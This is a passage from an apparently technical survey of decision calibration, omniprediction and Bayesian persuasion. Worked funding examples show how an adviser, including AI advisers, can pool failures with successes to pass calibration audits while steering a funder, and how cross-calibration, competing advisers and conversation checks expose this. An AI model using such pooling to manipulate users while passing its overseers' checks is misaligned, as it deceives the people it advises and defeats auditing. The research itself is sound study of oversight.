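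If the adviser merges cases and states their average, the long-run frequency in the group will match the forecast. Conversely, suppose the adviser has forecast 50% on many days. The frequency of the event on those days approaches the average of the true probabilities, so the forecast can pass only if that average is 50%. Every forecast that passes is therefore an average of honest ones. This means an adviser can hide differences between cases but can't invent differences that its information doesn't support.

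The adviser's best long-run payoff therefore equals the best payoff in the corresponding persuasion problem. The adviser doesn't need to promise to follow a rule because the record already binds it to one.

A calibrated forecast can be far from what the adviser knows, as an application to a financial app shows. Each day the market is either good or bad, with a 95% chance of staying as it was the day before. The app therefore knows that today's chance of a good market is either 5% or 95%. It gains from a reputation for precision, but it also earns money while its users research the market for themselves, and precise forecasts shorten that research. Its best strategy is to announce only 15% or 85%. When the true chance is 5%, it announces 15% eight times out of nine and 85% once, and it does the reverse when the true chance is 95%. Of the days announced at 85%, eight in nine have a true chance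 of 95% and one in nine has a true chance of 5%, which averages to 85%. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, even though the app sometimes announces 85% when it knows the chance is 5%.

### Learning the best forecasts from data

In Jain and Perchet's model, the adviser knows the true probabilities. Tang and colleagues show that an adviser who has only past cases can still find the forecasts that benefit it most. They treat decision calibration as a constraint, so the adviser maximises its own payoff over all forecasts whose error for each action is at most some tolerance γ.

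The adviser has a finite list of candidate predictors, each of which turns the known features of a case into a forecast, and may choose among them at random. Random choice is useful because biased predictors can balance each other. Here are two crude ones for the funding example:

| Predictor | Projects funded | Successes forecast among them | Actual successes | Forecast minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
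| 0.5 for every project | 100 | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| 0.5 for each success, 0 for each failure | 30 | 15 | 30 | −15 |

Suppose that for each project the adviser uses the first predictor with probability 3/7 and the second with probability 4/7. The expected errors are then 60/7 in each direction, so they cancel. Every success gets a forecast of 0.5, and each failure gets 0.5 with probability 3/7. This is the pooling scheme again, with 60 funded projects on average.

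The algorithm finds such mixtures by playing a game between a learner, who acts for the adviser, and an auditor:

1. The auditor puts a price on each possible bias. For a single funder there are four, because the forecasts can be too high or too low for each of two actions.
2. Using past cases, the learner picks the predictor with the highest payoff for the adviser after subtracting the price of its biases.
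3. The auditor raises the prices of the biases found in that predictor relative to the others.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, and the adviser then chooses at random among all the predictors that the learner picked.

In the example, suppose the price is two fees per success. The learner pays this for each success by which the forecasts for funded projects are too high, and receives it for each success by which they are too low. The first predictor is then worth 100 − 40 = 60 fees, and the second is worth 30 + 30 = 60. At a lower price, the learner prefers the first predictor, whose forecasts are too high, so the auditor raises the price. At a higher price, the learner prefers the second, and the auditor lowers it. If these are the only candidates, the learner ends up picking the first in about 3/7 of rounds and the second in about 4/7.

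For *N* decision-makers with *m* actions each, *d* forecast quantities and |*H*| candidate predictors, the algorithm needs on the order of

log(|*H*|*Ndm*/δ)/ε⁴

past cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the adviser's payoff is then within ε of the best that the list allows, and the calibration error is at most γ + ε. With one funder, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 175,000 cases if the unstated constant is 1. An error of 0.1 would only limit the funder's swap regret to 0.8 per project, and reducing it to 0.01 would require 10,000 times as many cases. But the number doesn't depend on how many different kinds of case exist, which makes the method usable when the adviser could never learn the probabilities for each kind separately.

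For a single decision-maker, Tang and colleagues compare this adviser with a Bayesian sender who knows the full distribution. They first prove that every rule for revealing information corresponds to a fully calibrated predictor whose forecasts are the receiver's updated expectations, and vice versa. They then use the merging argument to match fully calibrated predictors with decision-calibrated ones that give the adviser the same payoff. So an adviser with enough past cases does at least as well, up to ε, as a fully informed sender limited to the rules that the same list of predictors can produce.

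That limit can matter a lot: if the list contained only constant forecasts, the fully informed sender would do just as badly as the adviser. For yes-or-no outcomes and a finite number of kinds of case, Tang and colleagues show that a list of every way to assign those kinds forecasts from a suitably fine grid is enough to match any other predictor, apart from a small increase in calibration error. But the logarithm of that list's length grows in proportion to the number of kinds, and so does the amount of data in the formula. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can always find the best predictor on the list. For neural networks, this means relying on ordinary training to come close.

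An adviser who trains a predictor for profit, with decision calibration as the only constraint, should expect the predictor to learn the pooling scheme even if nobody thought of it.

### What the funder keeps

Because decision calibration rules out swap regret, the decision-maker earns at least as much as the best fixed action would. The funder's best fixed action is to reject everything, which earns 0, and the funder also earns exactly 0 under the pooled forecasts.

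This minimum is still useful to a funder who doesn't know the success rate. If 70 of the projects were going to succeed, funding everything would earn 70 − 30 = 40, so the funder would be guaranteed at least 40 without having to know that 70 would succeed.

The funder in the example earns only the minimum because it accepts any project that is expected to break even. A funder who insisted on a forecast of at least 0.75 would earn more. The adviser could then pool only 10 failures with the 30 successes, so the funder would fund 40 projects and earn 20. But the funder would also turn away projects honestly forecast to have a 60% chance of success.

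A smooth best response has a similar effect. With β = 10, as in the earlier example, the funder accepts a project forecast at 0.5 only half the time, so pooling at 0.5 earns the adviser about 30 fees, no more than honest forecasts would. The adviser does best by pooling about 18 failures with the 30 successes at a forecast of about 0.625. It then collects about 44 fees, and the funder earns about 11.

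In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study how much a human decision-maker, the receiver, could gain in general from an AI adviser who pursues a different goal. The receiver answers *n* yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct answer. The adviser knows all the answers and scores a point each time the receiver says yes. Both know the prior probabilities, and the adviser commits to a rule for what to tell the receiver, as in Bayesian persuasion.

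The funder's problem fits this model if a correct decision means funding a success or rejecting a failure. Without advice, the funder rejects everything and is right about the 70 failures. It makes 100 correct decisions with honest advice and 70 with pooled forecasts, the same as with no advice.

The bound comes from adding the number of correct decisions to the number of funded projects. Funding a project is correct only if the project succeeds, so a successful project adds at most 2 to this total and a failed one adds at most 1. With 30 successes among the 100 projects, the total is at most 130. Honest advice reaches 130 with 100 correct decisions and 30 funded projects, and pooling reaches it with 70 and 60. So if the adviser gets n projects funded, the funder can make at most 130 − n correct decisions.

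To show that the adviser can always secure a good number of yeses, Yachbes and Tardos let it draw a second, imaginary set of outcomes from the prior and show the receiver both sets without revealing which is real. Any project that succeeds in at least one of the two sets then has at least a 50% chance of success, so the receiver says yes. With a 30% success rate, the receiver says yes to an average of 51 out of 100 projects. The adviser's best rule does at least as well as this one.

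These steps prove that an adviser that plays its best rule closes at most half the gap between the receiver's score without advice and a perfect score. For the funder, that means at most 85 correct decisions. The receiver gets at least half the answers right by guessing from the prior alone, so the adviser can raise the receiver's score by at most a factor of 3/2.

If the answers are independent, the receiver gains nothing, because the adviser can run the pooling scheme on each question separately. Links between answers help the receiver, because blurring one answer can reveal something about another. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six linked questions in which the receiver expects 3.1 correct answers without advice and up to 3.9 under the adviser's best rule. This is about 1.26 times as many, so the true limit is between 1.26 and 1.5. These figures assume that the adviser always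 wants a yes, whatever the truth. An adviser who lost two fees for each failed project, for example, would have no reason to pool failures with successes.

### Is truthful pooling manipulation?

The answer depends partly on what the adviser claims the forecast to be. Suppose the adviser sorts projects into "promising" and "hopeless" and publishes the success rate of each group. Everything it publishes is true, and a funder with no better source is right to act on it. Many honest reports are equally coarse. A teacher who reports only whether a student passed also withholds detail, and may have good reasons, such as simplicity or privacy.

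The purpose can also be benign. Tang and colleagues describe a government agency that forecasts farming conditions and wants farmers to grow a varied mix of crops, and an electricity supplier whose forecasts of stress on the grid encourage people to save power. In both cases, people act on forecasts that are unbiased for the choices they make, and the forecaster pursues a goal that most of them probably share.

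An adviser who presents 0.5 as its own estimate for a particular project is harder to defend, because for 30 of the projects it knows that the chance is 0. Similarly, most people would call it a lie if they learned that the financial app had announced 85% when its own estimate was 5%, however good its long-run record. Jain and Perchet describe the app's forecasts as "accurate", which is true of the groups but not of that day's forecast.

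The way the adviser chooses its groups also counts against it. It adds 30 failures to the successes because that is the most the funder will tolerate. This is similar to a teacher setting the pass mark to maximise a commission from employers, and few people would accept simplicity as the teacher's excuse.

The funder does no worse than it would with no adviser, but it loses 30 compared with having an honest one. Which comparison matters depends on what the adviser owes the funder. A client who pays an analyst can reasonably expect the analyst's actual opinion, so an analyst who pools for profit is manipulating the client. A buyer has a weaker claim to know everything the seller knows.

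The funder may never find out which kind of adviser it has, because an adviser who honestly couldn't separate those 30 failures from the successes would issue the same forecasts and leave the same record. An auditor needs information beyond that record to tell the two apart.

### Competition among advisers

A second adviser with a different bias may have a reason to reveal what the first conceals. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user who consults several AI advisers, none of which shares her goals. Each adviser commits to a way of answering. The user knows how each one answers and makes the best use of their answers.

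Suppose two advisers know which projects will succeed, and both value the funder's payoff. Adviser A also gains 1.5 for every funded project, while adviser B loses 1.5.

| What the funder learns | Projects funded | Funder's payoff | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The pooled forecasts | 60 | 0 | +90 | −90 |
| Everything | 30 | +30 | +75 | −15 |

If the funder learns nothing, A can raise its payoff from 0 to 75 by revealing everything. If the funder sees only the pooled forecasts, B can raise its payoff from −90 to −15 in the same way. So neither outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no adviser can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

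The same reasoning rules out every outcome in which the funder earns less than 30. The two biases cancel, so the average of A's and B's payoffs always equals the funder's payoff. If the funder earns less than 30, this average is lower than it would be after full disclosure, so at least one adviser must be worse off. That adviser can bring about full disclosure alone.

Collina and colleagues require only that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs comes close to the user's. With payoffs between 0 and 1, there must be weights *w*ᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

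|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action *a* and outcome *y*. Here *U*ᵢ is the payoff of adviser *i* and *u* is the user's payoff. In geometric terms, the user's payoff lies close to the convex hull of the advisers' payoffs, apart from a constant. In every equilibrium, the user then gets at least what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her, minus 2ε. The error counts twice because the average can be off by ε both in the equilibrium and after a switch to full disclosure.

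This first theorem holds, for example, when a single adviser could tell the user enough to find her best action. A second theorem doesn't require this, but it assumes that the user tries all the advisers and then consults only the one that serves her best. An adviser who wants to influence her must first be chosen, and the surest way to be chosen is to give the most useful answers.

In the main example, a doctor consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's objective combines good treatment for patients with a preference for its sponsor's drug. If every relevant company sponsors a model, averaging these objectives cancels the preferences for particular drugs and leaves the doctor's own goal.

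Two opposed advisers are not always enough. If one collects a fee for every funded project, the other collects a fee for every rejected one, and neither cares which projects succeed, no weighted average of their payoffs depends on success. The theorem then gives the funder no useful guarantee. (Other work covers some contests between directly opposed advisers. Ravindran and Cui proved in 2020 that such advisers reveal everything under a technical condition, which Collina and colleagues note can hold only if every situation calls for a different action.)

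The advisers also have to take each other into account. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, when the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor prefers convictions, the defence lawyer prefers acquittals, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. If each plans as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor says nothing useful, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer describes every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent, the largest share of guilty defendants for which the judge will still acquit. The judge then expects 5/3, instead of the 2 she would get if every verdict were correct. She could also get 5/3 by convicting everyone without listening to either adviser.

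A large set of advisers would come close to meeting the condition if each adviser's payoff were the user's own plus independent errors that average zero, because the average of their payoffs would be close to the user's. For two actions and two outcomes, the paper's formula requires about 254 advisers to get within 0.1 with 95% probability. But real models probably share many errors because their developers use similar data and methods, and averaging doesn't remove shared errors.

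Collina and colleagues tested the condition on 1,000 moral scenarios and on film ratings. They created 100 advisers by rephrasing the instructions to a language model, then looked for the weighted combination that best matched a target, which was another set of the same model's answers for the moral scenarios and the average human rating for films. The best combination with weights summing to 1 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's on the moral scenarios and about 71% lower on films. Simple averaging did worse than the best single adviser on films, so the weights matter. In a third test, combinations of nine language models matched individual people's answers to opinion polls better than any single model did.

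These experiments support the idea that a combination of a group's members can be a better match than any single member. They are weaker evidence for the condition itself, which limits the largest error over all actions and outcomes. A combination can have a low average error and still be far off in the cases that an adviser would exploit.

The researchers also computed equilibria for small games in which a user tries out up to six advisers and picks one. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, and in some games it equaled the bound. Adding a second adviser often brought a large improvement. The games had only a few situations and actions, so they could search for the worst equilibrium directly.

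Competition requires more of the user than decision calibration does. A funder who checks calibration needs only a record of forecasts and outcomes. The user in this model has to know how each adviser answers in every situation and draw the right conclusions from what they tell her. The advisers also have to reach an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute in larger games.

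## Which further checks expose information that an adviser withholds?

The pooled forecasts pass because the earlier checks sort projects only by the forecast or by the funder's action. A funder who also looks at the projects can find out more. Suppose the funder can see whether each project has an experienced team (category A, 30 of the 100 projects) or a new team (category B, the other 70). Category A has 25 successes and 5 failures, and category B has 5 successes and 65 failures. The adviser still forecasts 0.5 for all 30 successes and 30 of the failures, including the 5 in A, and 0 for the remaining 40 projects.

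| Funded projects | Number | Successes forecast | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| Category B | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Both | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The forecasts are unbiased over all 60 funded projects, but they are too low by 10 successes in A and too high by 10 in B. The funder can discover this after a single round, because the success rate in A is 0.33 above the forecast and the standard error with 30 projects is at most 0.09. The funder needs outcomes only from projects it funded, so it doesn't have to fund a sample of the rejected ones.

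The forecasts fail decision cross-calibration, a condition that Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, use alongside decision calibration. It compares the decision-maker's action with the action of some other rule *c*, which uses only visible features *x* of the case. For all actions *a* and *b*, the condition requires

E[(*Y* − *f*) · 1{best response to *f* is *a*, and *c*(*x*) = *b*}] = 0.

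Here the comparison rule is to fund A and reject B. Adding up the equations for all *b* gives decision calibration, so forecasts that meet the new condition exactly are also decision calibrated.

### How much steering remains

An adviser who knows about this check can still pool projects within each category. At least half of the funded projects must still succeed, but now in each category separately. All 30 projects in A can be funded, because 25 of them succeed. Only 5 projects in B succeed, so the adviser can get at most 10 funded there.

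| Projects | Forecast | Successes | Funder's action | Funder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in A | 0.83 | 25 | fund | +20 |
| 10 in B | 0.5 | 5 | fund | 0 |
| 60 in B | 0 | 0 | reject | 0 |

The adviser's fees fall from 60 to 40, and the funder's payoff rises from 0 to +20. Honest advice would lower the fees to 30 and raise the payoff to +30, so the adviser still gains by hiding 10 failures among the funded projects.

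The funder's +20 is what it would earn by funding all of A and rejecting all of B. In a category with *n* projects and *s* successes, the adviser can get 2*s* projects funded, or all *n* if 2*s* is more than *n*. The funder then earns 2*s* − *n* if that is positive, and 0 otherwise, which is also what it would earn from the better of funding or rejecting the whole category. An adviser who wants as many fees as possible therefore leaves the funder with no more than it could earn by funding or rejecting each category as a whole, though the funder doesn't need to know either category's success rate to earn this amount.

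### From one rule to many rules

A real funder can see more than one feature. With 20 yes-or-no features, checking each one separately means comparing 80 averages, one for each feature, value and action. Checking every combination of features would create about 2 million groups, nearly all of them empty. Researchers therefore choose a collection of rules, called a comparison class, and check the forecasts against each rule.

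Omniprediction is the matching guarantee about payoffs. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues introduced it in *Omnipredictors* (2022). An omnipredictor is one predictor that serves a whole family of decision-makers. Each of them, by best responding to its forecasts, does at least as well as the best rule in the comparison class would do for that person. If *u* is a payoff function in the family, *C* is the comparison class and ε is a small permitted error, this means

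E[*u*(best response to *f*, *Y*)] ≥ E[*u*(*c*(*x*), *Y*)] − ε for every *c* in *C*.

Decision-makers may have different best rules, but they all use the same predictor. A company can train this predictor before it knows who its customers are, because a customer needs only the forecast and their own payoffs to choose a best response.

This guarantee also rules out some useless forecasts that calibration allows. For example, the constant forecast of 0.3 fails if the comparison class contains the rule "fund A", because that rule earns 20 and the funder would earn 0 by following the forecast.

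The guarantee breaks down into two kinds of unbiasedness. The first is decision calibration, and the second is that forecasts are unbiased among the cases in which each comparison rule would take each action. (Papers call the second kind multiaccuracy.) If payoffs are linear in the outcome, the proof takes three steps:

1. By decision calibration, the real payoff of the best response equals the payoff that the forecasts imply for it.
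2. In every single case, the best response has at least as high an implied payoff as the action that the comparison rule would take.
3. Because the forecasts are unbiased among the cases in which the rule takes each action, the rule's implied payoff equals its real payoff.

The best response therefore earns at least as much as the rule. Step 3 fails with the original pooled forecasts, which predict 15 successes in A and so imply a payoff of 15 − 15 = 0 for the rule "fund A". The rule actually earns 25 − 5 = 20. The forecasts were right that the funder's own payoff would be 0, so the whole shortfall of 20 comes from their error about the rule's payoff.

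Previously, the usual way to achieve omniprediction was to combine multiaccuracy with full calibration. The proof shows that decision calibration can replace full calibration, which matters most when the adviser forecasts many quantities.

### Why each combination matters

The proof doesn't need cross-calibration, since step 3 looks only at the comparison rule's actions. The check on combinations gives a stronger guarantee. Here is another set of 100 projects, of which 50 succeed:

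| Projects | Forecast | Successes forecast | Actual successes | Funder's action | Payoff if funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in A | 0.6 | 15 | 20 | fund | +15 |
| 25 in B | 0.6 | 15 | 10 | fund | −5 |
| 25 in A | 0.4 | 10 | 5 | reject | −15 |
| 25 in B | 0.4 | 10 | 15 | reject | +5 |

The forecasts are unbiased among the funded projects, among the rejected ones, in A and in B. The funder earns +10 by using them, but would earn 0 by applying either "fund A" or "fund B" to all 100 projects. So the funder has no reason to replace the forecasts with either rule.

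But the funder could use the two rules to correct the forecasts. It would earn 15 + 5 = 20 by funding only projects in A when the forecast is 0.6 and only projects in B when it is 0.4. Lu and colleagues call the largest gain of this kind decision swap regret. It compares the decision-maker's payoff with what it would have earned by replacing each action with its own comparison rule. Ordinary swap regret is the special case in which each comparison rule always takes a single action, and omniprediction is the case in which the same rule must replace all actions.

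Decision calibration and cross-calibration together rule out decision swap regret for linear payoffs. The proof changes only at step 3, where the rule now depends on the decision-maker's action, so the forecasts must be unbiased in each combination. Every row of the table has a gap of 5 successes, so all four combinations fail.

Lu and colleagues achieve both conditions online, using the algorithm from *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* with an extra running total for each combination. For *K* actions, *d* quantities, *M* decision-makers and *R* comparison rules, decision swap regret per forecast is at most about

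*LK*√(ln(*dKMRT*)/*T*)

after *T* forecasts, ignoring a constant, where *L* measures how strongly payoffs respond to the outcome. After 10,000 projects, the bound for the original funder is 0.13 per project with one comparison rule and 0.19 with a million. As with a longer list of decision-makers, a larger class costs more in computing time than in data.

### A different rule for each forecast

A still stronger version lets the comparison rule change with every forecast value. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023) show in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* that three such conditions, which look quite different, are equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes.

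One such check is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 in work on fairness. It requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. For example, it would rule out a lender's model that is accurate on average for all applicants with a forecast of 0.8 but too pessimistic about the young ones. In the swap version, an auditor can look for bias in a different group at each forecast value.

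Swap omniprediction tests a predictor against an opponent who sees the forecast value and then picks both a loss function and a comparison rule. The best response to the forecast must do at least as well on average as the opponent's rule. In swap agnostic learning, the loss is always squared error and the opponent picks only the rule. A predictor that passes this test still passes swap omniprediction for every convex loss, under some technical conditions.

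Correcting bias reduces squared error. For example, the 60 projects that the pooling adviser forecast at 0.5 have a total squared error of 60 × 0.25 = 15. An opponent who forecasts 25/30 for those in A and 5/30 for those in B lowers it to 8.3. More generally, if the errors at some forecast value are correlated with a rule, adding a small multiple of that rule to the forecast reduces the squared error. A predictor that no such change can improve must therefore be multicalibrated.

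It is more surprising that multicalibration is enough for every convex loss. Consider the cases with forecast *v*, and a comparison rule that assigns each case a number, such as an amount to invest. Multicalibration means that this number is uncorrelated with the outcome in these cases, so successes and failures receive the same average amount. With a convex loss, investing that average in every case gives an average loss no higher than varying the amount. Because the cases succeed at rate *v*, the best response to *v* does at least as well as any other single amount.

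Convexity is essential here. Suppose a rule scores all 30 successes in the pooled group 0.5, half of the failures 0 and the other half 1. Successes and failures both average 0.5, so the score is uncorrelated with the outcome, but anyone who funds only the projects that score 0.5 makes no mistakes. Multicalibration for the score misses this information. Decision cross-calibration would detect it if the comparison class included the rule "fund projects that score 0.5", because that condition depends on the action rather than the score.

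Gopalan and colleagues found that swap multicalibration adds little to ordinary multicalibration, because the known algorithms for multicalibration already achieve the swap version. Swap omniprediction, however, is strictly stronger than ordinary omniprediction. Their paper left open whether some fairness condition exactly matches ordinary omniprediction.

Swap omniprediction also implies full calibration, so it is at least as hard to achieve. Lu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the comparison rule depend on the decision-maker's action instead of the exact forecast. In the two-category example, the original funder loses nothing from this change, because the forecasts of 0.83, 0.5 and 0 that brought the adviser 40 fees are already multicalibrated for A and B. The more demanding check therefore wouldn't reduce steering any further.

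### Payoffs that are not linear

Steps 1 and 3 of the proof require payoffs to be linear in the outcome. When they aren't, forecasting a different or additional quantity can help, as it did for the funder who needed revenue above 0.6. Suppose a decision-maker chooses a number *a* and loses (*a* − *y*)², where *y* is a project's revenue. This loss equals *a*² − 2*ay* + *y*², which is linear in *y* and *y*². An adviser who forecasts expected revenue and expected squared revenue can therefore serve everyone with this loss.

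For any loss that changes at a limited rate as the outcome changes, Lu and colleagues divide the range of outcomes into small steps and forecast the probability of each. If the loss changes by at most 1 over the range and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, one quantity requires 10 probabilities, and ten quantities require 10 billion. For a single quantity such as revenue, a short list of probabilities is therefore enough to approximately serve people with any revenue target.

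Some payoffs used in economics have shorter lists of quantities. One is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is a product of powers of the inputs. For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 200 quantities instead of 10 billion, ignoring constants. But the same construction can multiply forecast errors by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of inputs (about 22,000 for ten inputs with weights up to 1), so even the short list can require a lot of data.

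The largest improvement is for a single numerical outcome. Earlier sample bounds for omniprediction grew exponentially as the permitted error shrank, even for convex losses. The bounds of Lu and colleagues grow only polynomially and don't require convexity.

Forecasts over several classes still require many cases. According to *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026), by Hu, Tian and Yang, the general result from Lu and colleagues needs about (1/ε)^(4*k*+2) cases for *k* classes and an error of ε. Hu, Tian and Yang need about (1/ε)^(*k*+1) in their own setting. With three classes and an error of 0.1, and ignoring constants, that would be 10^14 cases for the general result and 10,000 for theirs.

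### Can one forecaster serve everybody?

As described earlier, a forecaster can keep everyone's regret to about √*T* for a yes-or-no outcome without visible features. When there are visible features, this is no longer possible. In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) prove that no forecaster can guarantee that all decision-makers with bounded payoffs do nearly as well as they would with the better of just two other predictors.

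In the argument, coin tosses decide whether each project succeeds, and each funder has a sharp threshold. The first predictor forecasts a number *x* for each project. The next *x* is lower after a success and higher after a failure, and each change is half the size of the previous one. However the tosses land, some threshold lies below every *x* that preceded a success and above every *x* that preceded a failure. A funder with this threshold could have followed the first predictor and made no mistakes.

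The second predictor always forecasts *x* + 1/4, so it is perfect for a funder whose threshold is 1/4 higher. A forecaster who copies the first predictor serves the first funder well but soon leads the second to reject everything, including all the successes. Nobody can tell in advance which funder will matter, and Liu and colleagues show that any forecaster can cause someone to lose at least *T*/12 more than they would have lost by following the better predictor.

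The difficulty disappears if no single threshold carries too much weight. Suppose a funder with threshold *v* loses 1 − *v* on each rejected success and *v* on each funded failure. Squared error is a weighted sum of such funders' losses, with equal weight on every threshold from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues consider all losses whose weight at *v* is at most a constant divided by *v*(1 − *v*). These losses are called mixable and include squared error and log loss. They achieve regret of order *T*^(1/3) for all mixable losses at once, and prove that this is the best possible order, up to logarithmic factors.

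These are the rates for *F* comparison predictors, without constants or logarithms of *T*. The last column uses a million forecasts and 1,000 predictors.

| Decision-makers covered | Total regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error and log loss only | ln *F* | 7 |
| All mixable losses | *T*^(1/3) (ln *F*)^(2/3) | 360 |
| All losses that change at a limited rate | √(*T* ln *F*) | 2,600 |
| Everyone with bounded payoffs | at least *T*/12 | 83,000 |

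A single forecaster can achieve the first three rates at the same time. It can also handle sharp thresholds if it has a finite list of them. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) gives a bound of order √(*T* ln(*FM*)) for *M* listed losses, using any standard online learning method that can handle the list. The last row is therefore a problem for a public forecasting service, but not for the original funder, whose threshold is known.

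Recent work narrows the gap between the swap versions and the ordinary ones. *Fast Rates for Swap-Agnostic Learning of Proper Losses* (2026) reaches the *T*^(1/3) rate when the comparison predictor may change with the forecast. The method permits larger errors for swaps that would change the forecasts a lot, because such swaps also tend to make the forecasts worse. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) cites the same rate for smooth losses when there are no features. For data from a fixed population, *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) achieves swap multicalibration by searching only for groups in which the forecasts are biased overall, without searching separately at each forecast value.

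### What a comparison class can miss

In the two-category example, no rule that uses only the category can separate the 25 successes in A from the 5 failures, so the adviser can hide those failures however many calibration tests the funder adds. The adviser can hide less under a larger class of rules, but even a large class may force the adviser to reveal surprisingly little.

Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, study rules that act on a weighted sum of a case's features, with a limit on the size of the weights. They prove that for yes-or-no outcomes an omnipredictor needs only one such sum, even though the best weights for one decision-maker may be poor for another. Some forecast that depends on a single weighted sum does at least as well as every rule in the class, for a broad family of convex losses.

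With *d* features and *K* possible outcomes, the number of sums required is at most the smaller of *K* − 1 and *d*, and some cases need that many. A hospital with 100 measurements per patient and seven possible diagnoses could therefore receive forecasts that keep only six numbers from those measurements. This holds even if the outcome depends on the features in a far more complicated way, so an adviser who understood those complications could leave them all out and still be an omnipredictor for this class.

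The theorem establishes that such a forecast exists, but the general method for learning one may take exponential time. Even so, it shows that omniprediction guarantees the decision-maker a minimum payoff without requiring the adviser to share everything it knows, or even everything it has learned from features that both of them can see.

### Using a second forecast

The funder can also use another adviser's forecasts as a feature. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* gives an example in which two calibrated forecasts reveal something that neither shows alone. Applied to 90 projects, it looks like this:

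| Projects | First adviser | Second adviser | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 31 to 60 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 61 to 90 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The funder can work out the last column without seeing any outcomes. The second adviser forecasts 2/3 only for the first 30 projects, so 20 of them must succeed. The first adviser's forecasts imply 20 successes among the first 60, which leaves none for projects 31 to 60. The funder would fund 30 projects and earn +10 if it followed either adviser alone, but it funds 60 projects and earns +20 with both.

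Each adviser is fully calibrated but fails cross-calibration when the comparison rule is to follow the other adviser. Among projects 1 to 30, for example, the first adviser predicts 10 successes, but 20 occur. Two calibrated forecasts usually don't determine the success rates completely. When they don't, the paper uses linear programming to find the rule with the best worst-case payoff.

This method doesn't require the advisers to cooperate, and unlike in the earlier model of competition, neither has to respond to the other's incentives. But both advisers must be calibrated, and they must have pooled the projects differently. If they had pooled them the same way, the second forecast would add nothing.

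### Letting the two parties answer each other

The funder can act as the second adviser. It might first propose to fund every project in A, hear the adviser's suggestion, and then revise its proposal. Conversation calibration applies the check on combinations to such an exchange. In the version for actions, one party's forecasts must be unbiased given both the action it now suggests and the action the other party last proposed. For the adviser's first reply, this requirement is the same as cross-calibration with the rule "fund A".

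*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies two parties who see different features of the same case. For example, a doctor may notice a patient's mood or smell, which are hard to enter into a computer, while a model has learned from more patients than any doctor could see. The two parties take turns stating forecasts, without sharing their features, and learn the outcome after the last turn.

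Conversation calibration makes them agree quickly. Suppose one party last forecast *v*′ and the other now replies with *v*. If the reply is unbiased for every pair of values, its error is uncorrelated with the change from *v*′ to *v*, and therefore

E[(*Y* − *v*′)²] = E[(*Y* − *v*)²] + E[(*v* − *v*′)²].

Each reply reduces the mean squared error by the mean squared disagreement. If the typical disagreement were 0.1, each reply would lower the error by 0.01. For outcomes between 0 and 1, this could continue for at most 100 replies, however many features the parties have.

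A funder and an adviser can agree without combining what they know. This example adapts one about two coins from Collina and colleagues. Suppose a project succeeds if the team is new and the method is old, or if the team is experienced and the method is new, and all four combinations are equally common. The funder sees only the team and the adviser sees only the method. Each honestly forecasts 0.5 for every project, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although together they could have predicted every outcome.

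In a contrasting example, a project's revenue is the average of two independent scores, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The adviser sees the first score and forecasts 0.25 if it is 0 and 0.75 if it is 1. The funder, who knows the second score, can infer the first from the forecast and calculate the revenue exactly.

The two examples differ in what each party can learn alone. Collina and colleagues state a weak learning condition on three sets of models: those that use the first party's features, those that use the second party's, and those that use both. The condition requires that whenever a model using both parties' features predicts better than a constant, some model using only one party's features also does, if only slightly. The average of two scores satisfies this condition, but the example with teams and methods doesn't. Linear models with limited weights satisfy it in general.

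Under this condition, the final forecasts are nearly as accurate as the best joint model. For this, the parties need more than conversation calibration. Among the cases with any given pair of successive forecasts, no model that uses one party's own features may predict better than that party did. The proof then works as follows:

1. The parties soon reach a turn at which they nearly agree, so neither party's models can improve on the shared forecast at any of its values.
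2. If some joint model were better overall, it would also have to be better at one of those values, where the forecast is a constant.
3. By the weak learning condition, one party would then have a model that beats the constant there, which contradicts step 1.

Later turns can only reduce the squared error, so the result carries over to the end of the exchange. The condition is necessary for an argument of this kind, because whenever it fails, Collina and colleagues can construct forecasts that a joint model improves on but neither party's own models do. They also give an example with linear models in which the two parties' independent forecasts aren't enough to match the best joint model, so the parties have to respond to each other's forecasts.

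When there are many quantities to forecast, the parties can exchange only their recommended actions. For example, a doctor and a model would each recommend a treatment and revise it in response to the other's recommendation. The final treatments do about as well as the best joint rule if both parties are decision calibrated and cross-calibrated given the other's last recommendation, and if a similar weak learning condition holds for rules that choose actions. The amount of data and the number of turns needed grow only polynomially with the number of quantities and actions.

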